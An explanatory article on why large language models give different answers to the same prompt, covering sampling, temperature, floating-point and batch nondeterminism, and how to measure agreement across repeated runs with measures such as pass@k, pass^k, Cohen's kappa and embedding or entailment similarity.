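# Measuring the reliability of AI answers that vary, and using the measures in groups

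## Why does the same prompt give different answers, and what does reliability mean then?

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs, and people now ask them questions at work that they would once have asked a colleague or a lawyer. Unlike a calculator or a database, these systems can give different answers to an identically worded question. Often only the phrasing differs, but sometimes one answer is "yes" and the other is "no".

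A team of four wants to know whether a supplier contract lets it leave early without a fee. One member pastes the contract into a chat, asks the question and gets "yes". A second member repeats the same prompt in nine new chats, which brings the total to seven "yes", two "no" and one "depends". Each of the ten is a *run*, meaning one complete answer that starts afresh from the same prompt. The way the answers to one prompt divide over many runs is the *answer distribution*, and these ten runs give the team a rough estimate of it. Nobody on the team knows the right answer yet. With only the first run, the team would have gone into its meeting with a plain "yes", though that run could have produced a "no" instead.

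Asking the question afresh each time matters because the model's input includes more than the visible question. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that it can also include earlier conversation, stored memory, retrieved documents and hidden instructions. Four colleagues who type the same question into their own long-running chats may therefore be sending four different inputs, and any disagreement between the answers would tell them little about how consistently the model answers that question.

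### One token at a time

A model does not write a sentence in one go. It works in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

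$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer text.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example in which a customer-service assistant has only four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between the rows below.

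| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, something other than the front-runner comes out a bit more than one time in three. At 0.5 that falls to about one time in eight, and at 2 it happens more often than not. (Two further settings, top-k and top-p, cut off the unlikely tail before the draw.)

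To draw a token, the software lays the four probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.5 gives "look up the order" and a draw of 0.7 gives "escalate the case". An algorithm that imitates chance generates these numbers from a starting value called the *seed*. The same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, so if everything else in the computation also stays the same, the model writes the same text again.

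Developers used to turn the temperature down to get steadier answers. Several recent models don't allow this, so teams using them have to accept the variation. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default temperature of 1. Another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, gives this as the general rule for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off.

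### How one token changes the rest

Every token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small difference early on can grow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different sequences of just 20 tokens. A few of the choices along the way change the answer substantially, but most hardly matter. Whether an answer opens with "Under the contract" or "According to the contract" probably changes nothing a reader would care about.

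In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that change where an answer ends up. They took complete answers from GPT-3.5 to questions from seven tasks. At each token, they substituted plausible alternatives, had the model finish the text many times from there, and recorded the outcomes. They found many *forking tokens*, whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. Their simplest example is a question about the current British head of state. If the model writes "The current year is 2021" before answering, it names Queen Elizabeth, but if it writes 2024 instead, it names King Charles. More surprisingly, some forking tokens were punctuation marks or spaces. In one trivia question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the probability shifted sharply to another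 actress, Mia Sara.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) contains similar cases from Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model newer than GPT-3.5, on school maths problems. In one, the solution begins "There are 4 friends". If a comma comes next, the solution leaves out the birthday host, but if the next word is "invited", it counts the host and gets the right total. The researchers produced the switch by altering the model's internal computation and offer the cases only as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such forks are in the newer model.

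Bigelow and colleagues point out that by the time a model reaches the last words of its answer, the earlier text has largely settled what those words will be, so their probability can be close to 100%. Suppose the fork in the contract example comes early, when the model starts with either the clause on notice periods or the schedule of charges. The seven runs that began with notice periods then end in "yes", and the two that began with the charges end in "no", each with near-certainty at the final word. Someone who looked only at the end of one run would miss the fork, which shows up when the model starts again from the prompt.

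### Why temperature zero does not settle it

At a temperature of zero, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the top-scoring token every time, a method called *greedy decoding*. This involves no random draw, so the same prompt should give the same text, but the text often still varies.

The best-known demonstration is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The lab got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

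The root cause is rounding. Computers usually store the numbers inside a model in *floating-point* form, which keeps only a limited number of significant digits, and rounding after each step makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. The next two fours are lost the same way, so the total is 1,000. If the machine adds in pairs instead, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and their sum, 1,008, rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,012. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of these additions for every token.

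The order of addition can change between two identical requests because it depends on how many requests the server is handling together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a row of four numbers and a chip with two processing units. When one request is alone on the chip, the chip splits the row so that neither unit sits idle, and computes (a+b)+(c+d). When four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each unit to take whole rows and add each one from left to right, as a+b+c+d. Both are correct ways to add, but they can give different results, as the three-digit machine shows. A popular explanation was that a graphics chip (GPU), the kind of processor that runs most LLMs, works on many parts in parallel and adds them in the order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly wrong for LLMs. When it repeated the same large matrix multiplication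 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit.

The size of that group of requests, the *batch*, depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same batch gives the same output, but a user can't control which other requests are in it. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) therefore warns that someone who tests a system only in the evening, when traffic is low, may miss variation that appears when traffic is high.

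Differences this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Adding the same numbers in a different order can make "butter" the more likely token, and the recipes differ from that point on. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how far token probabilities moved when they ran four models on four types of chip, 50 times per setting, with the same test questions placed in different batches. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and by similar amounts whatever the model or chip, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved.

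The softmax explains this pattern. With only two candidate tokens, a shift of 0.04 in the gap between their scores moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.51, but moves a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.9904. Fu and colleagues also note that raising the temperature flattens the probabilities without changing which token is most likely, whereas rounding noise can change it.

Counting answers at temperature zero is therefore a poor way to find out how likely each answer is. Although "New York City" appeared in only eight texts, or 0.8%, the model may well have given that phrase a probability close to 50%, with rounding usually tipping the result the other way. To see the answer distribution, a team needs to run the model with sampling switched on.

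*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of GPUs, like batch size, can change a model's answers. It reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different chain of thought. A provider can also update the model, and users have no setting to prevent this.

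### The dispute over removing the variation

Engineers can remove the batch effect by rewriting the *kernels*, the small programs that do the chip's arithmetic, so that the order of additions stays the same at any batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts were identical. But the kernels are slower. In the lab's test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. On larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the amount of text a server can produce by up to 74%. Their system recovers much of the loss by keeping the fast kernels, running each prompt's first pass alone, and then padding every batch to one fixed size.

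*LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to go through the slow kernels, and output fell by 56%. This may be why, as the paper suggests, providers largely reserve repeatable answers for debugging and verification. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant kernels still give different results on different types of chip, and proposes a stricter kind of arithmetic to prevent this.

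Thinking Machines Lab thinks fixed output is worth the trouble. It rejects as "defeatism" the view that a little extra noise does no harm in a system that is already probabilistic. With fixed output, if a developer changes a prompt and the answer changes, the developer can tell that the prompt caused the change. Another researcher can repeat an experiment and get the same text, and an investigator can replay a failed run if somebody logged the inputs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed runs as diagnostic controls for these jobs, but warn that such runs do not show how the system will behave in everyday use.

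Joshi and colleagues argue the opposite, that "deterministic inference kills". They reason that a model defines a whole distribution of possible answers to any prompt, and someone who sees one fixed answer does not see the others. In the recipe example, greedy decoding would give "eggs" every time, and nobody would learn that "butter" was almost as likely. Fixed output can also hide rare failures. If a model produces a harmful answer in one run out of fifty, a test that always takes the most likely path may never find it. Joshi and colleagues also report that models which look perfectly reliable on standard prompts fail substantially more often when someone rephrases them. This last finding seems a weaker argument against fixed output, since a tester could give the rephrased prompts to a deterministic system just as easily.

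The two sides object partly to different things. Thinking Machines Lab wants to remove rounding noise, which nobody chose and which carries little information about the question. Joshi and colleagues object mostly to the effects of greedy decoding, which means looking at a single answer per prompt. A server can remove the noise and keep the sampling. Zhao and colleagues guarantee that the same prompt with the same seed gives the same text, regardless of other traffic on the server, while a different seed gives a new draw. Ten seeds would give the contract team ten separate runs, each of which anyone could replay later on the same hardware and software. The remaining dispute is whether that is worth the loss of speed, and whether people who already have a fixed answer will bother to ask for nine more. The second worry seems more serious. If a system returned "yes" ten times because it reused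 one seed, the answer would look very reliable, but the team would have learned no more than from one run.

Joshi and colleagues concede that fixed output is useful for debugging and audits, and they separate three kinds of stability that people often confuse. *Bitwise* stability means that the text is identical. *Distributional* stability means that the share of each answer stays about the same, so another batch of runs next week would again be mostly "yes". *Semantic* stability means that the meaning stays the same even if the words change. The contract team needs bitwise stability only if it wants to replay a run. It needs distributional stability for its count to hold for later runs, and ideally it would like the model's answers to be semantically stable.

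### What "reliable" can mean

When answers vary, "reliable" can refer to several properties, and a system can have one without another. The cases in the table are invented but plausible.

| Property | Meaning | A case that has it | What the case lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of answers that are correct | In every round of testing, 80 of 100 contract questions get a correct answer, but the 20 failures fall on different questions each time | Consistency |
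| Consistency | The degree to which repeated runs give the same result, correct or not | All ten runs give "yes", and the contract does charge a fee | Accuracy |
| Robustness | How far performance holds when the wording or the working conditions change but the task does not | Under every wording, 70% of the answers are correct, and each comes with a stated confidence of 95% | Calibration |
| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct | Answers with a stated confidence of 60% prove correct 60% of the time; after a change of wording, only 40% do | Robustness |

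People most easily confuse consistency with robustness, because both describe answers that stay the same. Suppose the team asks "Can we leave early without a fee?" and gets "yes" in ten runs out of ten. They then ask "Will it cost us anything to end the contract early?" and again get "yes" all ten times. Each wording gives perfectly consistent answers, but the two answers contradict each other. Repeating the original prompt, however often, cannot reveal this problem. Rudd and colleagues warn that a small change in wording, spelling or even spacing can change a response dramatically. They recommend testing for this, for instance by adding stray spaces, swapping characters or having another model rewrite the prompt.

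The team's split of seven, two and one measures only consistency. It shows that the model does not settle on one answer to this prompt. The majority does not prove accuracy, because all seven "yes" runs may rest on the same misreading of the same clause. The team has tried only one wording, so it has not tested robustness. It also cannot measure calibration with a single question, because checking whether answers scored at 70% are right 70% of the time takes many questions with known answers. The single "depends" answer is worth checking before the team accepts the majority, because it is correct if the fee depends on something missing from the prompt, such as the date the team plans to leave.

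## How often do repeated answers agree?

The contract team's ten runs gave seven "yes", two "no" and one "depends". For a single question, those counts are enough to describe the runs. A team that has tried a hundred questions, or wants to compare two models, needs a measure to summarize the counts, and different measures can give very different numbers for the same runs.

A reader has to sort the answers into categories before counting them. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, and in the contract example the reader can usually pick out the "yes" or "no" from a longer reply. Other free text needs grouping by meaning, which takes more work. The table applies five common measures to the ten runs.

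| Measure | What it counts | Ten contract runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest answer | Runs that gave the most frequent answer | 7 of 10 = 0.70 |
| Pairwise agreement | Pairs of runs that gave the same answer | 22 of 45 = 0.49 |
| Total agreement | Questions on which all runs gave the same answer | 0 of 1 |
| pass@3 | Groups of three runs with at least one correct answer | 119 of 120 = 0.99 |
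| pass^3 | Groups of three runs with only correct answers | 35 of 120 = 0.29 |

The values for pass@3 and pass^3 are for the case where "yes" is correct. The other measures don't depend on which answer is correct, so the team can use them before anyone knows.

### Agreement on a single question

Ten runs form 45 pairs. The seven "yes" runs form 21 matching pairs, the two "no" runs form one, and the single "depends" run matches no other, so 22 of the 45 pairs match. If two colleagues each got their answer from a different one of these runs, they would be slightly more likely to disagree than to agree, even though 70% of the runs gave "yes".

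Unlike the share of the most common answer, pairwise agreement depends on how the remaining answers divide. It would be 0.53 if the other three runs had all given "no", but 0.47 if they had given three different answers. Comparing pairs also works for outputs that only partly overlap. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) averaged a distance over all pairs of runs to compare the lists of themes that eight models found in customer feedback.

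Researchers often report the opposite of agreement, a *flip rate*, but they define it in different ways. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, subtract the share of the most common answer from 1, which gives 0.30 for the contract runs. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the matched pairs of repeat trials that end in different decisions. Applied to all 45 pairs of contract runs, 23 of which differ, that method would give 0.51.

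Some flip rates measure how often a model drops its answer when a user challenges it, or how often a correct answer becomes wrong after someone rewords the question. Neither measures agreement between repeated answers, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

### Agreement across every run

The strictest measure counts only the questions on which all runs match. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) call it the *total agreement rate* over N runs and distinguish two versions. TARr@N ("r" for "raw") requires the same text, character for character. TARa@N requires only the same extracted answer, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as a match.

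Repeated replies can give the same answer much more often than they use the same wording. When Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on professional accounting questions, the full text was identical on 4.6% of the questions, and the extracted answer on 66.7%. A person who only wants the answer can ignore the full-text figure. That figure matters more if a program has to read the replies, because an unexpected format can cause it to fail or misread them.

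Total agreement tends to fall as the number of runs, N, grows, even if the model stays the same, because another run can only break a perfect match, never restore one. If a model gives the same answer to a question 95% of the time, two runs agree about 90% of the time, ten runs all agree about 60% of the time, and twenty runs all agree only about 36% of the time. A TARa@3 of 80% is therefore a much weaker result than a TARa@10 of 80%, and a total agreement rate means little without its N. Expected pairwise agreement, by contrast, doesn't depend on the number of runs.

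The choice of measure also affects how stable a model looks in a single study. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 answered eight questions about each of two research papers, repeated 30 times. Of the 480 responses, 443 (92.3%) were stable, which apparently means that they matched the most common answer to the question. But only 11 of the 16 questions (69%) got the same answer in all 30 runs. If that is what "stable" means, the 37 unstable responses all came from the other five questions, where about one response in four differed from the most common answer.

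### Right at least once, or right every time

The measures pass@k and pass^k (pronounced "pass at k" and "pass hat k") count correct answers instead of matching ones. As Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, explain, pass@k comes from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. They introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, in which an AI has to succeed each time. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed on a task, their estimates are:

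$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. Ten runs contain 120 groups of three. Only one group, made up of the two "no" runs and the "depends" run, lacks a "yes", so pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99. In 35 of the groups all three runs gave "yes", so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29.

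*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the estimate of pass@k from groups is unbiased, meaning that it averages out at the true value over many repeated evaluations. Treating 0.70 as the exact chance of a correct answer instead gives $1 - 0.3^3 = 0.97$ for pass@3 and $0.7^3 = 0.34$ for pass^3. On average, this method makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high, because 0.70 is only an estimate from ten runs.

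The model's pass@3 is 0.99 and its pass^3 is 0.29 because the two measures describe different ways of using it. If the team gets three answers and hands them to a lawyer who can recognise the correct one, the lawyer will almost certainly find it among them. If three departments each ask once and act on whatever they get, all three act correctly only 29% of the time. Both measures equal 0.70 when $k = 1$, and as $k$ grows, pass@k moves towards 1 and pass^k towards 0. If the correct answer were "no", pass@3 would be 0.53 and pass^3 would be zero.

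A high pass@k helps only if somebody can tell which answer is correct. The contract team can't do that yet, so it can't use the 0.99.

For a set of tasks, researchers calculate either measure for each task and then take the average. They can't calculate pass^k from the average success rate alone, because it also depends on how success varies between tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks in τ-bench. If it had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would be $0.61^8$, or about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, because the model succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

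*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports results for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, on 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in similar shares of their runs, 58.3% and 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on 46.9% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, so it could do nearly all of them but was unreliable on most.

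### Agreement that chance would produce

Two runs can agree often just because one answer is very common. Suppose a team asks a model whether each of 100 contracts allows an early exit without a fee, then repeats all 100 questions.

| | Second run: "yes" | Second run: "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **First run: "yes"** | 80 | 7 |
| **First run: "no"** | 7 | 6 |

The two runs agree on 86 contracts, which gives a raw agreement of 0.86. But each run gives "yes" 87 times. If we shuffled the second run's answers randomly among the contracts, the runs would still agree on about 77 of them, because $0.87 \times 0.87 + 0.13 \times 0.13 = 0.774$.

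*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare two human raters, subtracts this expected agreement $p_e$ from the observed agreement $p_o$. It then divides by the largest improvement over chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.774}{1 - 0.774} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than the shuffled answers would give. If the two runs had agreed on 43 "yes" and 43 "no" answers, with the other 14 split evenly, raw agreement would still be 0.86, but kappa would be 0.72.

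Kappa is low because the second run often fails to repeat a "no", as the table shows. It repeats 80 of the first run's 87 "yes" answers (92%) but only 6 of the 13 "no" answers (46%). Those 13 cases should concern a team that mainly wants to catch the contracts with a fee, though the problem isn't apparent from the raw agreement of 0.86.

Still, kappa can be too harsh. If 87 of the contracts do allow a free exit, the many matching "yes" answers may reflect correct reading by both runs rather than luck. The same model could also get a higher kappa on a more balanced set of contracts without being any more consistent, so comparing kappas between different sets of questions is risky. Reporting raw agreement and kappa together, ideally with the four counts, avoids most of these problems.

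*Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the academic Klaus Krippendorff, works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, 0.14 in this example. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between two answers drawn at random from all 200, of which 174 are "yes" and 26 are "no". $D_e$ is 0.227, so alpha is also about 0.38. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of runs and with missing answers. On a rating scale, it can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

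In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), three models each rated answers to 30 questions in three separate runs. A content filter blocked Claude Opus 4.7 on two of the questions, leaving some ratings missing. The researchers treated each run as a rater and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was much less consistent when rating whether an answer kept to the scope of the question than on the other criteria.

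Neither kappa nor alpha is useful for a single question. The observed and expected disagreement for the ten contract runs come from the same ten answers, so alpha is exactly zero, as it would be for nine "yes" answers and one "no".

### The first repeated-run studies

Atil and colleagues were among the first to measure systematically how much repeated answers vary. They took five models that companies host online (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral) and ran each ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, including college mathematics, European history and logic puzzles. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, so in theory each model should have given the same answers every time. Yet on some tasks a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst run.

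They also calculated a best possible score (pass@10), which counts a question as correct if at least one of the ten runs got it right, and a worst possible score (pass^10), which requires all ten to be right. On the accounting questions, GPT-4o had a median accuracy of 74.5%, a best possible score of 89.0% and a worst possible score of 57.8%, so it was right in some runs and wrong in others on 31% of the questions. Its total agreement was 66.7%, so it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on about 9% of them. The widest gap between the best and worst possible scores was Mixtral's on college mathematics, where it got 75% of the questions right at least once and 3% right every time.

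On one set of logic puzzles, however, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions. Shorter answers were generally more consistent, perhaps because a longer answer has more places where a forking token can occur.

These results come from models that are no longer current. Agreement would probably have been lower with sampling switched on, as it is in everyday use.

### How a steady average hides unsteady answers

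Two models can be hard to tell apart by their total scores even if one answers much less consistently. For example, one model might always get the same 600 questions right on a test of 1,000, while another has a 60% chance of getting each question right. The first scores exactly 60% every time, and the second usually scores within about three points of 60%. But from one run to the next, the second model would switch between right and wrong on almost half the questions. Fang and colleagues explain that when one answer changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the two changes cancel out in the average.

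*Eureka* (2024), a broad evaluation of large models, includes an early example. Over three runs on geometry problems, GPT-4 Turbo gave inconsistent results in 19.3% of cases. This inconsistency could not be seen from its average scores and their standard error.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models the same general-knowledge questions ten times and called a question consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched. When they raised the temperature of deepseek-llm-7b, a small model, from 0.3 to 1.0, its average accuracy fell only from 48.5% to 46.5%, but the share of consistent questions fell from 74% to 34%. At each temperature, its accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point across the ten runs.

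The medium-sized models in that study did much better. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, was consistent on 94% to 98% of the questions, depending on the temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that poor consistency is mostly a problem of small models, which seems too optimistic. Their prompt required the letter of the answer first, and they usually cut the output off after three tokens, so the models couldn't reason their way to different answers. The questions were also fairly easy for the larger models.

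Far more capable models have also been unstable on harder questions. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests AI systems on 200 multiple-choice questions that involve a program for simulating water chemistry. GPT-5.1, using tools, answered the whole set four times. Its total score had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, but it was right all four times or wrong all four times on only 41% of the questions.

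An average flip rate can also hide which questions get consistent verdicts, since few questions may be close to the average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeatedly judged which of two responses was better for each of 29 questions. The flip rate averaged about 14%, but many questions never flipped and others came close to 50%, where a verdict is about as informative as a coin toss.

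Repeated runs sometimes give stable results. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on exam questions about Scrum, a method of managing projects, and found that their ranking stayed the same over five runs. With one type of prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's total varied by only 0.2 points. Rewording can reveal further instability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that it typically changed a model's accuracy by no more than five points but could change whether the answer was correct on up to 23% of questions.

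The most detailed evidence for 2026 comes from research mathematics. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 questions with known answers and had three models attempt each one 20 times.

| Model | Correct runs | Right at least once | Right all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75 questions | 27 questions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40 questions | 5 questions |
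| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44 questions | 1 question |

GPT-5.5 was right all 20 times on 27 questions, never right on 25, and right only some of the time on 48. If it had had a 52% chance of being right on every question, it would almost certainly not have been right all 20 times on any of them. Its 52% average therefore combines questions with very different success rates.

Which of the other two models is better depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 solved more questions at least once, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had more questions that it solved every time. A mathematician who can check an answer might prefer Claude, and someone who can't would prefer Gemini, though neither would be a safe choice on these questions. Many runs failed because the model gave no answer, which happened in 31% of GPT-5.5's runs and 58% of Gemini's. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from limits on time or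 length rather than from the models reaching different answers.

### The newest models

Stump and colleagues tested newer models on the same 100 questions in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved 91. Each model had only one attempt this time, so the scores don't show how stable the answers were. Four questions went unsolved by all the new models, but weaker models had already solved two of them when given 20 attempts, which shows what repetition can add.

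In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave several of these newer models 25 difficult mechanics problems three times each. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run. GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same family, solved 24 at least once but only 16 in all three runs. On the first run alone, the two models' scores were too close to separate them with confidence using 25 problems.

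The same study shows the risk of relying on a few runs. Yang and Wang also made 30 problems physically impossible, for example by stating a load that the beam could not carry. A model should report that these problems cannot be solved. Claude Opus 5 did so on 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 in its first three runs. In a new collection started about a day after the first, it did so on only 12. The prompts and the reported model name had not changed, and the model's success on the solvable versions barely changed.

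The categories may partly explain this. In the first collection, three recent models, including Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in total. In all 12 replies the model pointed out the flaw, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version and labelled the original "solved". A reader would have seen the warning, but a program that read only the label would have counted a failure. When Yang and Wang let the models choose the label "flawed" and asked for a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30. Yang and Wang could not determine whether the provider had changed the model between the two collections or its answers vary more than three runs had shown.

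## How can agreement be measured when answers are free text?

The measures of agreement so far only work once somebody has sorted the replies into "yes", "no" and "depends". A person can sort ten replies about a contract in a few minutes. But a hundred questions with ten runs each produce 1,000 replies and 4,500 pairs to compare, so researchers usually let software decide which replies mean the same thing. Different methods can give very different results for the same replies.

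### Counting shared words

The simplest method compares the words. The *Jaccard* score divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The table compares each of two sentences with the sentence "The customer may terminate the contract early without a fee".

| Second sentence | Meaning | Shared words | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The customer may not terminate the contract early without a fee" | Opposite | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |
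| "Leaving before the end date costs nothing" | Same | 1 of 15 | 0.07 |

These sentences are made up, but the pattern is common. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found that reversed instructions scored about 0.72 against the original, while faithful rewrites scored about 0.06. Writers usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace nearly all the words when they restate it.

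BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures from machine translation and summarization, are based on shared sequences of words and have a similar weakness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ROUGE for grading answers. ROUGE's agreement with human graders was only 0.14, although the graders agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.80).

### Embedding similarity

An *embedding model* turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors $a$ and $b$ is their *cosine similarity*:

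$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 usually means that the texts have little in common. This method takes little compute because each answer goes through the model only once, and the rest is simple arithmetic.

The main problem is that two texts can be about the same thing but say opposite things about it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, which makes them insensitive to negation and opposites. In Frias's tests, replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" still gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that negating a long sentence about research grants left it more similar to the original (0.98) than adding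 "very well" after "may" did (0.96).

Frias also audited a working system meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 harmful changes in the test, because it flagged only similarity scores below 0.60 and every change scored far above that. Some embedding models can do better. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the best two models gave the paraphrase the higher score in roughly 80% to 90% of comparisons. But no single cut-off worked well for all the texts, and the test sets were small.

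Longer answers cause a further problem. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of open-ended answers for similarity in meaning. They then calculated how closely each automatic score's ranking of the pairs matched the people's ranking, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Automatic score | Rank correlation with human ratings of meaning |
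|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.53 |
| BLEU | 0.54 |
| Embeddings matched sentence by sentence | 0.61 |

Surprisingly, counting words did better than embedding whole answers. This is probably because all answers to one prompt share a topic, so their embeddings are close even when the details differ. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but people rated its similarity in meaning only 3 out of 5. With only 90 pairs, some of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

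### Testing whether each answer implies the other

A *natural language inference* (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "We can leave free of charge from March" implies "There is a way to leave free of charge", but not the other way round. Two answers count as equivalent only if each implies the other, a test called *bidirectional entailment*.

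*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual way to form groups. The first answer starts a group. The software compares each later answer with one answer from every existing group and adds it to a group if the two imply each other. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. With three groups, ten answers need at most 24 comparisons, each in both directions. Comparing every pair would take 45, and *HEDGE* (2025) notes that this approach needs much more computation than embeddings when there are many answers.

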